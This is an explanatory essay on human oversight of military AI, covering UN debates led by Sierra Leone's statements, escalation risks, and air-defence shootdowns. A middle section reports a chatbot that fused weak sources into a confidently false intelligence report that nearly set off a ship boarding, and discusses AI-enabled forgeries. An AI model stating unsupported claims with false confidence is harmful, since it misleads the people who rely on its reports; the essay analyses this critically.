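# Human oversight of military AI and the risk of unintended escalation

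## What Sierra Leone and other states asked for, and the terms they used

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort intelligence, suggest targets, guide drones and plan operations. Human oversight of military AI means that responsible people can understand, question and stop what such a system does or recommends, and answer for it. Diplomats have argued about this oversight for more than a decade. At first they focused mostly on weapons that pick their own targets, and their concerns were mostly humanitarian. A later worry is that a machine's error, or the speed of machines alone, might start or widen a war that no government had decided to fight.

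Both worries came up at the UN Security Council on 24 September 2025, in a three-hour open debate on AI. South Korea, which held the Council's presidency that month, called the meeting, and its president, Lee Jae-myung, chaired it. Secretary-General António Guterres opened by asking states to preserve human control and judgement in every use of force. Two computer scientists, Yoshua Bengio and Yejin Choi, then briefed the members. Heads of state and ministers spoke next, including Timothy Musa Kabba, the foreign minister of Sierra Leone, a small West African country in the last months of a two-year term on the Council.

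The speeches are available in the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), an unofficial transcript produced by speech-recognition software. It contains errors, such as "Kapa" for Kabba and, apparently, "a cemeteries" for "asymmetries". But the meaning is rarely in doubt, and press reports that day quoted one of Kabba's key sentences in the same words.

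### The four recommendations

Kabba ended with a list.

1. International organisations should work more closely with governments, peacebuilders, civil society, universities and companies to design AI systems that serve peace and development, especially in countries recovering from war.
2. There should be global norms that hold states and non-state actors accountable for developing or deploying AI with a "foreseeable risk of undermining peace, fueling conflict, or violating international law". Kabba wanted these norms to include a ban on turning generative AI against civilians and civilian infrastructure, safeguards against militarisation, a rapid response to misuse, and the "retention of human agency" wherever armed forces use AI in "the military domain".
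3. The UN should lead in building a fairer system of AI governance, with technology transfer, training and better cyber defences for poorer countries.
4. There should be a "comprehensive global mapping and risk assessment" of AI in military, peace and security uses, with regular updates. Kabba did not say who should carry it out.

Human control of military systems is one item within one of Kabba's four recommendations. Most of the speech was about development and fair access, and Kabba did not ask for a Council resolution in any of the four. Earlier in the speech, Kabba gave the Council a fairly modest role: encouraging good practice in peace operations, promoting safeguards for human agency, and ensuring compliance with international law.

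The second recommendation is the most ambitious and the least finished. The word "developing" would extend it to the companies that build the systems as well as the armies that use them, and "foreseeable" would put pressure on both to test for problems in advance. The proposed ban is odder because it names generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or computer code. Much of the software that helps a weapon find a target instead classifies what a camera or radar has picked up, so a ban on generative tools alone would not cover it. Deliberate attacks on civilians are also already illegal, whatever the tool. Perhaps Kabba meant AI in general. As worded, the demand for human agency would have more effect than the ban.

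The fourth recommendation got less attention than it deserved. Kabba justified it by citing a "clear lack of empirical data" about how much armies use AI in conflicts and with what effect. It is awkward to ask for binding norms while conceding in the same speech that nobody has surveyed what they would govern, but the two requests depend on each other. Nobody can judge which risks of a system were foreseeable without some record of how similar systems have behaved, and armies mostly keep that record secret.

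### Agency and oversight

Many people will know Kabba's speech from an Associated Press report carried by Newsday. It said that several speakers, including Kabba, wanted the Council to make sure that militaries do not use AI "without human oversight", so as to avert "potentially devastating escalations or misfires". This is a fair summary of the afternoon, since Panama and Denmark both explicitly called for human oversight and the United Kingdom spoke of unintended escalation. But the words "oversight", "escalation" and "misfire" do not appear in the transcript of Kabba's speech. In the sentence the Associated Press quoted, Kabba asked the Council to "promote safeguards to retain human agency in military uses".

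Sierra Leone had raised unintended escalation and human oversight nine months earlier, on 19 December 2024, when the Council met on the same subject with the US Secretary of State, Antony Blinken, presiding. According to the official record, the UN Security Council's *9821st meeting* (2024), Sierra Leone's representative, Mr Kanu, said that the use of AI in military systems, especially autonomous weapons, must address concerns about accountability, the law and "the potential for unintended escalation". He asked for "clear international standards that prioritize human oversight". The news report was therefore roughly right about Sierra Leone's position, though the earlier speech is better evidence for it. Neither passage has an equivalent of "misfires", but the word is still useful for an attack on a target that nobody with accurate information would have chosen, such as a friendly aircraft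 or an apartment block.

The phrase a government uses can matter. Suppose an air-defence battery fires at incoming missiles by itself unless its crew presses a stop button. The crew has a kind of oversight, because they watch, they can interrupt, and their commander can answer for the result, but the machine still makes the decision to fire. Human agency requires that people make the decision themselves, with enough information, time and authority to decide otherwise. A state that took Kabba's phrase literally would have trouble with that battery, though one that promised only oversight might not.

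Soldiers and engineers describe the two arrangements as having a person *in the loop* or *on the loop*. In the first, the system cannot act until someone approves each action. In the second, as in the battery, it acts unless someone stops it. These terms correspond only loosely to agency and supervision, because someone can approve every action without making a real decision. Neither Kabba nor Kanu discussed this problem. Bode (2026), a scholar of war at the University of Southern Denmark, addressed it the following June in UN talks in Geneva, in *The Life Cycle of AI in the Military Domain (Part 2)*. Bode defined human agency as "the intentional capacity to take actions and affect outcomes" and contrasted it with what Bode called nominal control, in which people appear to perform the legal, safety and ethical checks but lack the time, information or mental capacity to do so.

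If Bode is right, the presence of a person proves little about oversight, and a government can satisfy a rule that requires one without changing anything that matters. Diplomats negotiating about weapons have tried to address this problem with a third phrase, *meaningful human control*, which is meant to require that human involvement be substantial. African governments have used the phrase often, but it doesn't specify how much involvement is enough.

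### Which systems the speakers had in mind

Kabba named lethal autonomous weapons, robotic systems, nuclear command and control, and military applications "beyond weapon systems". Lee, speaking for South Korea, mentioned intelligence, surveillance, logistics, planning and command. These uses are very different, and people have a different role in each.

An autonomous weapon system, once someone activates it, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Air-defence systems do this in their automatic modes, as do some loitering munitions, which are drones that circle over an area until their sensors find a target and then fly into it. People exercise judgement beforehand, when they decide where to switch the weapon on, for how long and against what. After that, their control depends on whether anyone can call it back.

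Decision-support systems analyse information or recommend actions, which a commander then accepts or refuses. The simplest ones sort satellite pictures or plan supply routes, while others propose targets. At the December 2024 meeting, Slovenia's representative pointed to reports from Gaza that AI was being used to identify targets in crowded residential areas, with many civilian casualties. Guterres said that algorithms had reportedly already played a part in life-and-death decisions. Warning systems are also decision-support systems, since they assess what an enemy is doing and people then act on that assessment.

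Some newer decision-support tools use language models, which are AI systems that are trained on text and can answer questions, write reports and recommend a course of action. Kabba's phrase "generative AI" covers them. A language model can affect a crisis without being connected to a weapon, for example if a staff officer asks it what the other side's troop movements mean and passes the answer to superiors.

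Most of the diplomatic effort has understandably gone into autonomous weapons, because a weapon that chooses its own victims is the clearest case of a human no longer making the decision. The problem is harder to see with decision-support systems, which include a person by design and so formally satisfy a rule that a human must decide. Bode chose them as the best illustration of nominal control because operators' final say over targets does not by itself show that they exercise judgement. Kabba's wording, "the military domain", covers both autonomous weapons and decision support, so it is broader than the position Sierra Leone's region had adopted a year and a half earlier, which covered only autonomous weapons.

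Sierra Leone supported some uses of AI and did not ask armies to do without it. In December 2024 Kanu recommended AI for conflict prevention, proposing that machine-learning models be used to monitor troop movements and disruptions to trade for "patterns of escalating tensions". Kabba likewise put early warning first among the uses to encourage. Military intelligence services want technically similar software. A model could mistake an exercise for a mobilisation in either setting, but a mediator acting on the false alarm can do much less damage than an air force.

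### Why Sierra Leone asked

Kabba began by telling the Council that in every age Africa has suffered in the wake of great inventions. Ships carried Africans into slavery, he said, and gunpowder "decimated" them in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. (In the United Nations press summary, *Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It*, he blames "novel technology" for the slave trade, but the automatic transcript has "naval technology", which is the likelier reading.) This made the subject "quite visceral" for Africans. The history is limited as an argument about military AI, because it can't show how often a targeting program will err, but it does bear on who suffers from the errors. Those who build and sell a weapon have often lived far from the people it was first used on, which gives them weaker reasons to be careful. Algeria's foreign minister, Ahmed Attaf, made the same complaint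 about the present when he refused to see the continent become a "lab rat" for such technologies, above all military ones.

A second reason is the fragility of countries that have recently been at war. Sierra Leone's own civil war lasted from 1991 to 2002. Kanu said in 2024 that "the stakes could not be higher" for post-conflict and developing countries. Kanu warned that unchecked militarisation of AI could worsen regional insecurity, threaten peacekeeping and endanger civilians, and that AI-generated disinformation could divide fragile societies. Two weeks after Kabba's speech, a foreign ministry colleague addressed the General Assembly's disarmament committee. In *Statement*, Fawundu (2025) spoke "as a post-conflict nation" about the illicit trade in small arms, which prolongs wars and weakens the rule of law, and named AI and autonomous weapons as the next concern. He wanted West African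 standards of accountability for the purchase, transfer and deployment of autonomous weapons, in addition to any global standards.

The parallel with small arms is the strongest part of the case. Simple rifles could wreck West African states because they were cheap, durable and easy to smuggle. Governments in the region had already applied this reasoning to autonomous weapons at a conference of the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS) in Freetown, Sierra Leone, on 17 and 18 April 2024. Sierra Leone's president opened the conference and, in *Keynote Address* (Bio, 2024), called it the first African regional gathering on the subject. In the closing statement, *Communiqué of the Regional Conference* (ECOWAS, 2024), the delegates recalled that poor international regulation of arms had worsened the region's conflicts and terrorism. They feared that autonomous weapons would become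 easy to copy and trade, and so reach criminal networks and armed groups. Without specific rules, they wrote, this spread would bring "the risks of arms race and of conflict escalation" and undo efforts to build peace through economic and political integration.

ECOWAS called for a binding treaty with both prohibitions and regulations, a demand that is part of a longer negotiation. The delegates called meaningful human control "critical" to ethical, legal and humanitarian obligations, and could cite African precedents from 2021: a resolution of the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights and a statement by the African Group of states. But a human control requirement suits armies that have lawyers, training and a chain of command, and an armed group that has bought or copied a self-guiding drone will not have signed a treaty. For that danger, the transfer controls Fawundu asked for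 look more useful than any rule about who fires the weapon.

Kabba's third reason was the concentration of AI in a few countries and firms. This is partly a grievance about development, but it also bears directly on oversight. To understand and question a system, people need to know something about how it works, and a country that buys a targeting or surveillance system abroad may get the interface without that knowledge. It may not know what data the developers used, or in which terrain and against which kinds of vehicle they tested the system. An officer in that position can accept or ignore the system's advice but has little basis for weighing it.

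The African Union (AU), the organisation of all 55 African states, has moved in the same direction, slowly. Its Peace and Security Council took up AI at a meeting on 13 June 2024 and adopted the African Union Peace and Security Council's *Communiqué* (2024), which Kanu cited that December as especially close to Sierra Leone's view. As Kanu summarised it, AI should put people's well-being above the interests of technology companies or military objectives. The AU Commission, the union's executive, was to study the effects of AI on African peace and security, and there were to be frameworks to oversee its use in military operations. A ministerial meeting followed on 20 March 2025, the date on the address that Youssouf (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Impact on Peace, Security and Governance in Africa*, delivered as chairperson of the Commission. (In the transcript Kabba places it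 a day earlier.)

The study had still not appeared by the spring of 2026, and at a further meeting on 16 April ministers asked the Commission to "expedite" both the study and a Common African Position. In the resulting *Communiqué* (2026), the African Union Peace and Security Council favours rules in line with international humanitarian law and with "principles of meaningful human control", and expresses concern about the weaponisation of AI in conflict settings. The text is no more specific than that on military use. Most of its twenty paragraphs deal with data, electricity, funding, African languages and control over technology. In one of them the Council asks for the disclosure of source code. The stated purpose is to help Africa catch up, but an army would need much the same disclosure to check a foreign system before trusting it.

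### What the other speakers feared, and three kinds of escalation

Kabba said that military AI without enough human agency threatens peace, but he did not say how. Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, came closer to describing a mechanism than any other speaker that afternoon. He said that in that year's fighting between India and Pakistan, one nuclear-armed state had for the first time used autonomous loitering munitions and fast dual-capable cruise missiles against another. (A dual-capable missile can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead, and the side under attack cannot tell which.) He concluded that AI lowers the threshold for using force, because it makes war politically and practically easier. He also said that it shortens the time for decisions and diplomacy, and that it blurs the boundaries between domains, so that cyber operations, physical attacks and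 information campaigns combine in ways nobody can predict.

Asif was speaking for one side of the conflict about weapons he clearly meant to attribute to the other, and he named no case in which software had made an error. The cruise missile would be just as ambiguous without AI. Still, the three lessons are separate claims that correspond roughly to different ways a conflict can grow.

Escalation is a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict. Strategists divide it by what the side that escalates meant to do:

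- *Deliberate* escalation is intended as such. A government that is losing a border war bombs the enemy's capital to force a settlement.
- *Inadvertent* escalation follows when a side means the act but not its significance, because it crosses a line that the opponent holds. An air force destroys a radar station to protect its pilots, and the enemy, which relies on that radar for warning of a nuclear attack, concludes that one is coming.
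- *Accidental* escalation begins with an act that nobody intended. An automated air-defence battery shoots down a neutral country's aircraft, and that country enters the war.

Asif's lower threshold can lead to deliberate escalation, because leaders who can send machines instead of soldiers may choose force more readily. Blurred domains are more likely to lead to inadvertent escalation, because a state that believes it is only jamming a data link may be blinding a system its opponent regards as vital. Short decision times increase both risks by leaving less time to find out what has happened before someone responds.

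For the United Kingdom, David Lammy, then deputy prime minister, spoke more briefly of "the risk of miscalculation, the risk of unintended escalation", and of AI chatbots stirring up conflict. The first two risks overlap. A miscalculation is a decision to act on a false belief about the facts, or about what the other side intends or will do in return. If a government strikes first because an analysis program wrongly indicated that an enemy was about to attack, it escalates deliberately but for a mistaken reason. "Unintended escalation", a phrase both Lammy and Kanu used, covers inadvertent and accidental escalation, which call for different remedies.

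A person who must approve each shot, and who has the time and information to refuse, can prevent many accidents. That person is much less help against inadvertent escalation. The officer who approves the strike on the radar may have an accurate picture of the target but no idea what it means to the enemy, and a stop button does not supply that knowledge. Human agency is no protection against deliberate escalation, because the decision is already a human one. The demand that Sierra Leone and others made therefore addresses part of the danger they described. To address the rest, governments need to know more about each other's fears and have ways of talking quickly when something has gone wrong, which is separate from redesigning the machines. Asif seemed to recognise this. Besides a prohibition on applications without meaningful human control, he asked for communication between states about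 AI and nuclear weapons to reduce the risk of miscalculation.

Panama's foreign minister, Javier Martínez Acha Vásquez, said his country rejected systems that make lethal decisions without effective human intervention. He wanted oversight "at all critical stages", since anything less would hand legal and moral responsibility to a machine. That argument does not depend on error rates, so better engineering will not settle it. Attaf, for Algeria, wanted a human to take every decision to use lethal force. He also wanted to keep new weapons away from armed groups and curb the arms race. Nine months earlier, at the December 2024 meeting, Algeria's representative had explicitly linked AI to escalation, saying that AI deployed without adequate safeguards "has the potential to escalate conflicts". At both meetings, the states that wanted human control agreed on that conclusion far more than on the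 reasons for it, and a safeguard that satisfies one of those reasons may not satisfy the others.

### The American objection

Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, acknowledged that improper use of AI can "erode deterrence" and "create destabilizing effects". But he told the Council, "We totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" over AI, and said that broad overregulation would stifle innovation and make tyranny more likely. He said American national-security systems would meet the standards in American law.

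This was a change from December 2024, when Blinken, under the previous administration, told the same body that algorithms in weapons systems could malfunction and "accidentally spark a conflict". He said the Council should help to set international norms on AI and eventually to enforce them. He also took credit for guidelines, accepted by nearly 60 governments, under which senior officials are to oversee the development and deployment of military AI. Those guidelines were voluntary, so the two positions differ less in practice than their language suggests. Kratsios's objection was also slightly misdirected. Kabba had called for a "global governance framework", but a duty to keep people in charge of lethal decisions does not require a central authority, and each state could write it into its own military orders.

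Kratsios and Asif disagreed more sharply about speed. Kratsios listed "better, faster decision making" for soldiers and statesmen among the benefits of AI, while Asif, no more than an hour earlier, had listed shorter decision time among its dangers. Both can be right. A commander who learns in one minute what used to take ten gains nine minutes to think, unless the enemy has the same system or superiors expect the answer nine minutes sooner. When two opposing forces have similar tools, they tend to use the saved time to try to act first.

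Russia's ambassador said in 2024 that the Council was not the right platform for AI and that it was premature to discuss rules of responsible behaviour for weapons that use it. Its delegate objected to the venue again in September 2025. China supported human control and a central role for the UN. Russia and the United States can each veto a Council resolution, which may be why Kabba asked the Council only to encourage, promote and ensure, and addressed his larger requests to everyone else.

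## How a false AI-assisted report can set off a military operation

In the spring of 2026, the US military prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of an intelligence report that turned out to be false. An analyst had produced the report with the help of a chatbot. People made every decision, and no autonomous weapon was involved. CNN first reported the episode on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026).

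### The Chinese ship

The United States was at war with Iran at the time. The report stated that the ship was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme, and it alarmed the officers who read it.

The analyst who wrote the report worked for Special Operations Command, which runs the American special forces. According to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026), a detailed summary of CNN's account, the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii supplied intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest, which the analyst entered into a chatbot. The chatbot combined open sources with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications) from government databases and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report, and circulated it.

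Commanders planned to intercept the ship. Armed personnel prepared to board, and military aircraft took off. Officials examined the report more closely only just before the operation was due to start. They found that AI had helped to write it and that the chatbot was wrong about the cargo, and the boarding never took place.

This account rests entirely on anonymous sources, and some of it on very few. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) quotes CNN at length, citing four people who described the plan to intercept. Two of them said armed personnel were preparing to board. One of those two and one other person said aircraft were in the air. A single source called the AI-assisted report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". The first claim is about the document, but the second is a guess about what China would have done. Beijing might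 have settled for a furious protest, but it might also have had a warship nearby.

Nobody has said publicly which chatbot the analyst used, or whether it was a commercial or government product. The difference matters for secrecy but perhaps less for accuracy, since a former senior official told CNN that the internal tools are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick". CNN could not find out what the cargo really was. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) points out that it is also unclear how officials caught the error. (The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* credits an analyst with the discovery, but it appears to misread CNN, which identified the analyst only as the report's author.) How they caught it is the most important unknown, because a routine procedure would mean the military has a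 check that works, though alarmingly late, while one officer's chance suspicion would mean the military was lucky.

The Pentagon and the Pacific command did not answer CNN's questions. A defence official later told the Daily Beast that the department does not comment on specific intelligence reports or "alleged operational planning" (Ornedo, 2026, *Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*).

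Within days, three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, asked the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, and the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, to give inspectors general unrestricted access to investigate, according to IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026). They asked about the ship, an American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, and any similar undisclosed failures. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that investigators of the Minab strike found an analyst's note that had been missed. The senators sit on the committees that oversee intelligence and defence, so their concern carries some weight. But their letter cited public reports and spoke only of "potential AI-hallucination", so it does not independently confirm CNN's story.

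### How the uncertainty gets lost

The information passed through five stages between the manifest and the aircraft: raw data, the chatbot's inference, the formatted report, its circulation, and the order to prepare. Outsiders can't tell exactly where the doubts about the cargo disappeared because the documents are secret. But there is a typical way for doubts to disappear at each stage, which a hypothetical cargo can illustrate.

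Suppose the manifest lists vacuum pumps. A manifest records what shippers say they loaded, and the entries can be vague, badly translated or untrue. Vacuum pumps are used in uranium enrichment, but also in making computer chips and packaging food. Suppose also that a speaker in an intercepted phone call mentions a delivery to a research institute. The people who collected these two items know they are weak evidence but may not have written that down, and the analyst who receives the items in another command cannot see what they left out.

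The analyst now asks a chatbot what the cargo is. It replies that the ship is carrying pumps for uranium enrichment to a research institute. The pumps came from the manifest and the institute from the phone call, but the chatbot had no evidence that the pumps were for enrichment or that the call was about this ship. Its reply combines the supported and unsupported claims in one sentence, in the same tone.

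This happens because developers train a language model to continue a text with words that are likely to come next, based on the writing it has learned from. Where that writing covers a fact many times, the likely continuation is usually true. Where it covers a fact rarely or not at all, as with the contents of one container on one ship, the model can still produce a fluent sentence about it, whether or not the sentence is true. Later training can make the problem worse if developers reward correct answers but give zero to both wrong answers and "I don't know", because the model then scores better by guessing. Supplying the model with documents helps, but it can still misread them, confuse two similar ships, or fill a gap between two sources with something plausible. CNN's account suggests an error of this kind, since the chatbot did have sources to work from.

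Leading models differ widely in how readily they guess. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, takes the factual questions a model fails to answer correctly and measures how often it gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. This is not an overall error rate, because it excludes the questions the model got right. It also tests recall rather than the reading of documents, so it could not show how likely the ship error was. But an army could use it to identify models that tend to decline rather than guess, which a ranking by general ability does not show.

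The third stage, formatting, makes the report look as if a professional has weighed the evidence, and Ynet notes that military decision-makers are used to treating such documents as reliable. American analysts are supposed to state how confident they are and how good their sources are. A language model asked to produce a report in that style will include suitable phrases about confidence whether or not anyone has formed a view. Writing the report by hand is tedious, but it sends the analyst back to the sources, and an analyst checking them for a mention of enrichment would have found none.

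Once the report circulates, its readers see its conclusion but not the chatbot conversation behind it. Many will lack the clearance to access the intercepts. If two staffs brief the same commander from the same document, the commander may think that two independent sources agree. Readers also cannot assume that the sender made any particular check. Ornedo writes that, according to CNN's sources, different parts of the government use different AI tools and have no single set of standards for verifying their output.

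However uncertain the estimate, a commander must either send a boarding party or not, and must decide while the ship keeps moving. The resulting order no longer reflects any remaining doubt. Getting aircraft into the air was not necessarily a mistake, because waiting could have let the cargo through if the report had been true, and preparations can be reversed. It would have been reasonable to check the source during the preparations, but the check seems to have come only after them.

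People were in the loop at every point in this chain, so it would have satisfied a rule requiring human approval several times over. But Kabba had asked for human agency, which depends on having enough information to decide otherwise, and the commanders had only a confidently worded paragraph. Keating calls the episode a textbook case of automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's output too readily. That may be true of the analyst, but it describes the commanders less clearly, since they apparently did not know that a machine was involved.

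### How much a single warning is worth

The senators wrote that strong professional standards should ensure that "no disseminated intelligence product contains AI-generated errors". No intelligence service has ever met such a standard for human errors. It is more useful to ask how likely a report is to be right, which depends heavily on how many other ships somebody checked, a number the report may not include.

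In an example with invented numbers, a program screens 10,000 cargo manifests, one of which conceals nuclear components. The program detects 99 per cent of real cases and raises a false alarm on only 1 per cent of innocent ones.

- Expected true alarms: 1 × 0.99 = 0.99
- Expected false alarms: 9,999 × 0.01 = 99.99
- Chance that a given alarm is true: 0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 99.99) ≈ 0.0098, or about 1 per cent

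So the program flags about 100 innocent ships along with the guilty one. An officer who hears that the program is "99 per cent accurate" may conclude that a flagged ship is 99 per cent likely to be guilty, when the actual chance is about 1 per cent. Accuracy measures how often the program is right about ships whose guilt or innocence is already known. The officer needs to know how likely a flagged ship is to be guilty, which depends as much on how rare guilty ships are as on how good the program is.

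The result is very different if there was already good reason to suspect the ship. Suppose that one in ten of the ships an analyst asks about is carrying something. Then the same program's alarms are right about 92 per cent of the time (0.099 ÷ 0.108). Nobody has said whether the Chinese ship was under suspicion before the analyst consulted the chatbot, or whether it was one of many run through the system. Depending on the answer, the same report could justify boarding the ship or deserve little attention.

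Faster checks can produce more false alarms, even if the AI tool is as accurate as a human analyst. When checking a ship took an analyst two days, analysts checked only the ships they had cause to worry about. When it takes a minute, they can check all of them. Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 aimed to put leading models "directly in the hands of our three million civilian and military personnel", as quoted by The Jerusalem Post, which would let a very large number of people query them.

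A second check can make an alarm much more reliable, but only if its errors are independent of the first check's. If another program with the same error rates but independent errors examined the roughly 101 flagged ships, about one false alarm would remain alongside the true one, and the chance that a remaining alarm was true would rise to about 50%. Asking the same chatbot again, or a colleague who has read only its report, adds very little evidence.

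### When someone wants the analyst to be wrong

CNN's sources described the ship report as a mistake, not a trick. But a forged report would also get through every stage that this one did, and a forger can choose which ship and cargo to name and when to send the report.

Forgers have supplied false documents to intelligence services before. In March 2003, shortly before the invasion of Iraq, the International Atomic Energy Agency told the Security Council that documents describing an Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger were not authentic. The forgeries were crude, and one letter carried the name of a foreign minister who had left office years earlier. A language model with internet access would be unlikely to make that mistake. Generative AI can also produce a fake photograph of crates on a quayside, or a passable imitation of an officer's voice for a radio channel that the other side is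 known to monitor. Some of these deceptions require no access to secret systems, because the analyst's chatbot drew partly on open sources and anyone can publish a web page about a shipping company.

Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of Special Operations Command, says in Defense One's *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict* that his own staff have made fakes that outsiders probably could not have told from the real thing. He also expects AI agents to break into military data and alter it, and says the government is working to protect its systems. A counter-intelligence official told the same outlet that AI "has made deception scalable" and that every source of information will become increasingly suspect. The fear that a fake could set off a military operation is well founded, but none of the officials quoted in the article named one that had already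 done so. Bradley is also enthusiastic about AI's benefits. He says that faster analysis lets his forces carry out missions that were impossible a few years ago, and cites the rescue in April of an F-15 pilot shot down behind enemy lines.

Deception can cause miscalculation in two ways. First, a government may believe a fake and act on it. The fake could come from the apparent enemy, or from a third country or armed group that might benefit from a clash between two larger powers. Second, governments may stop believing things that are true. Suppose the boarding had been hours away and Beijing had offered video of the ship's hold to prove that the cargo was harmless. The video might have helped in 1993, but an American officer in 2026 would have had to wonder whether it was real, which would have made the best way of calming the crisis much less effective.

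### Bad intelligence before AI

One objection is that a false report can set off a military operation without a chatbot's help. This happened in 1993, in a case involving the same two countries and the same sort of cargo. The United States accused a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American warships and aircraft shadowed it for weeks. Inspectors finally searched its containers in a Saudi port and found no such chemicals.

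Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who studies wargames at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, partly agrees. "Before AI, we always had bad intel officers," she told Keating, meaning officers who do not ask where their data came from or tell colleagues how uncertain it is. She thinks AI makes this problem worse because "it's so much easier to be confident in the assessment" and harder to see where the data came from.

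Her second point seems the stronger. Human analysts can be overconfident too, but a superior can ask them why they thought the pumps were for enrichment. A chatbot asked the same question will produce an explanation that may have little to do with how it reached the answer. And while a careless analyst affects only their own reports, a flaw in a popular model can put the same mistake in hundreds of analysts' reports, which will then appear to confirm each other. The variety of tools in use across the American government should limit this, though not by much if most of them are copies of the same few commercial products.

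One of CNN's sources said that "AI allows you to get to a bad idea faster." The *Yinhe* affair went on for over a month, which gave three governments time to agree on an inspection. The length of the 2026 episode is not public, so it is impossible to say how much time the chatbot saved or whether a slower process would have caught the error sooner.

The objection is right that AI did not create this danger, and the *Yinhe* case shows that banning chatbots from intelligence work would not remove it. But AI may still have increased the danger, or it might reduce it if models catch more errors in human reports than they introduce. Finding out would require comparing how often AI-assisted and unaided reports are wrong, and one near miss that happened to reach the press is not enough to estimate either rate.

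## How automated weapons come to fire at the wrong target

Officials had time to recheck the report about the Chinese ship before anyone boarded it, but an air-defence crew may have one minute to decide whether to fire, and a mistake can kill people. Governments have investigated several of these mistakes in detail, and their inquiries are the best public evidence of how such mistakes happen.

The inquiries described here concern two American systems, Aegis and Patriot. Aegis links a warship's radar, computers and missiles, and Patriot is its rough equivalent on land. Both applied rules written by engineers, such as which speeds and flight paths mark an object as a missile, and did not use modern machine learning.

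### From radar echo to missile launch

An engagement has six steps, some of which overlap in practice.

1. *Detection.* A radar sends out pulses and picks up the echoes. If engineers set the threshold for a meaningful echo too low, birds and waves show up as objects. If they set it too high, the radar misses small drones. Interference can also create an object that does not exist.
2. *Tracking.* The computer joins successive echoes into one moving object, gives it a number, and works out its course, speed and height. When several ships share data, one aircraft can end up with two numbers, or an old number can pass to a different aircraft.
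3. *Classification.* The computer or an operator compares the track with known types. An aircraft descending towards an airfield can match the profile of a missile diving at the battery nearby.
4. *Friend-or-foe identification*, or IFF. The battery sends a coded radio query, and a transponder on a friendly aircraft replies automatically. A correct reply is good evidence of a friend. Silence is much weaker evidence of an enemy, because transponders break and airliners do not carry the military codes.
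5. *Threat ranking.* The system or crew orders the tracks by how soon each could do harm, mostly from heading, speed and distance. An airliner whose route passes over a ship ranks high for the same reasons an attacker would.
6. *Firing.* Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, with the operator in the loop, and an automatic mode, with the operator only on the loop. People can misunderstand an order at this point, or the missile's own seeker can lock on to something else.

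Early errors tend to go uncorrected because each step relies on the results of earlier ones. The main exception is identification friend or foe (IFF), which adds new evidence from the aircraft itself. IFF failed or misled the crew in three of the four shootdowns below.

### The Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that civil and military aircraft shared. About seven minutes later the ship shot down the airliner with two missiles, killing all 290 people on board.

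The crew believed that an F-14 fighter was diving at them. But the ship's data tapes recorded an aircraft that was climbing steadily and sending only a civilian code, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988).

The airliner's F-14 label came from the identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment. An operator selected the airliner as it left the runway, but the equipment kept querying the spot where the operator had first pointed it, and nobody changed that spot for almost 90 seconds. A military aircraft on the ground probably replied. *The Fog of War*, a Navy history (Cox, 2018), explains that a sailor then checked the flight timetable and found no match, partly because of the plane's lateness, the dark room and a time-zone difference.

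In the last minute or so, a petty officer repeatedly called out that the aircraft was descending. The officer advising Captain William Rogers on air defence passed this on without checking his own screen, which would have shown the aircraft climbing. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, in which people who are sure what is happening unconsciously distort new information to fit. One officer did jump up and say that the aircraft might be commercial, and Rogers acknowledged this by raising a hand.

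People misread correct data. The investigators thought that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the ship's computer, which suggests that adding people doesn't always make a weapon safer.

But the equipment made the mistake easier. The large screens in front of the captain could not show altitude. Operators read it as a number on a smaller display and had to remember the previous number to know whether the aircraft was climbing. Cox adds that the computer had changed the airliner's track number from 4474 to 4131 and given the old number to an American jet that was descending towards its carrier. When Rogers asked about 4474, he got accurate information about the jet instead of the airliner. The tapes are consistent with this account. About two minutes before the launch, an operator briefly called up 4474, which by then was 110 nautical miles away. The official report instead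 suggested that the cause was stress, or that someone had confused range with altitude.

The captain of a nearby frigate, USS *Sides*, correctly judged that the aircraft was an airliner, although his ship had less advanced equipment than the *Vincennes*. According to Cox, he did not pass this on because he assumed that the *Vincennes* had better information.

### Patriot in Iraq, 2003

On the night of 22 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew's display showed it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. They queried it, got no reply and fired, killing both of the Tornado's crew.

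The British inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), found that the Patriot crew had followed their rules of engagement. The causes lay further back:

- The criteria in the computer covered anti-radiation missiles available anywhere in the world, not just those Iraq might have had, and were broad enough to fit a descending Tornado.
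- The Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably a loss of power, that gave the crew no warning.
- Nobody had loaded the battery with a second, unencrypted IFF code that all coalition aircraft used.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace.

The crew had about a minute to decide, and the army had trained them to engage early and trust the system. If they had waited, the aircraft's path would have changed and the computer would probably have reclassified it.

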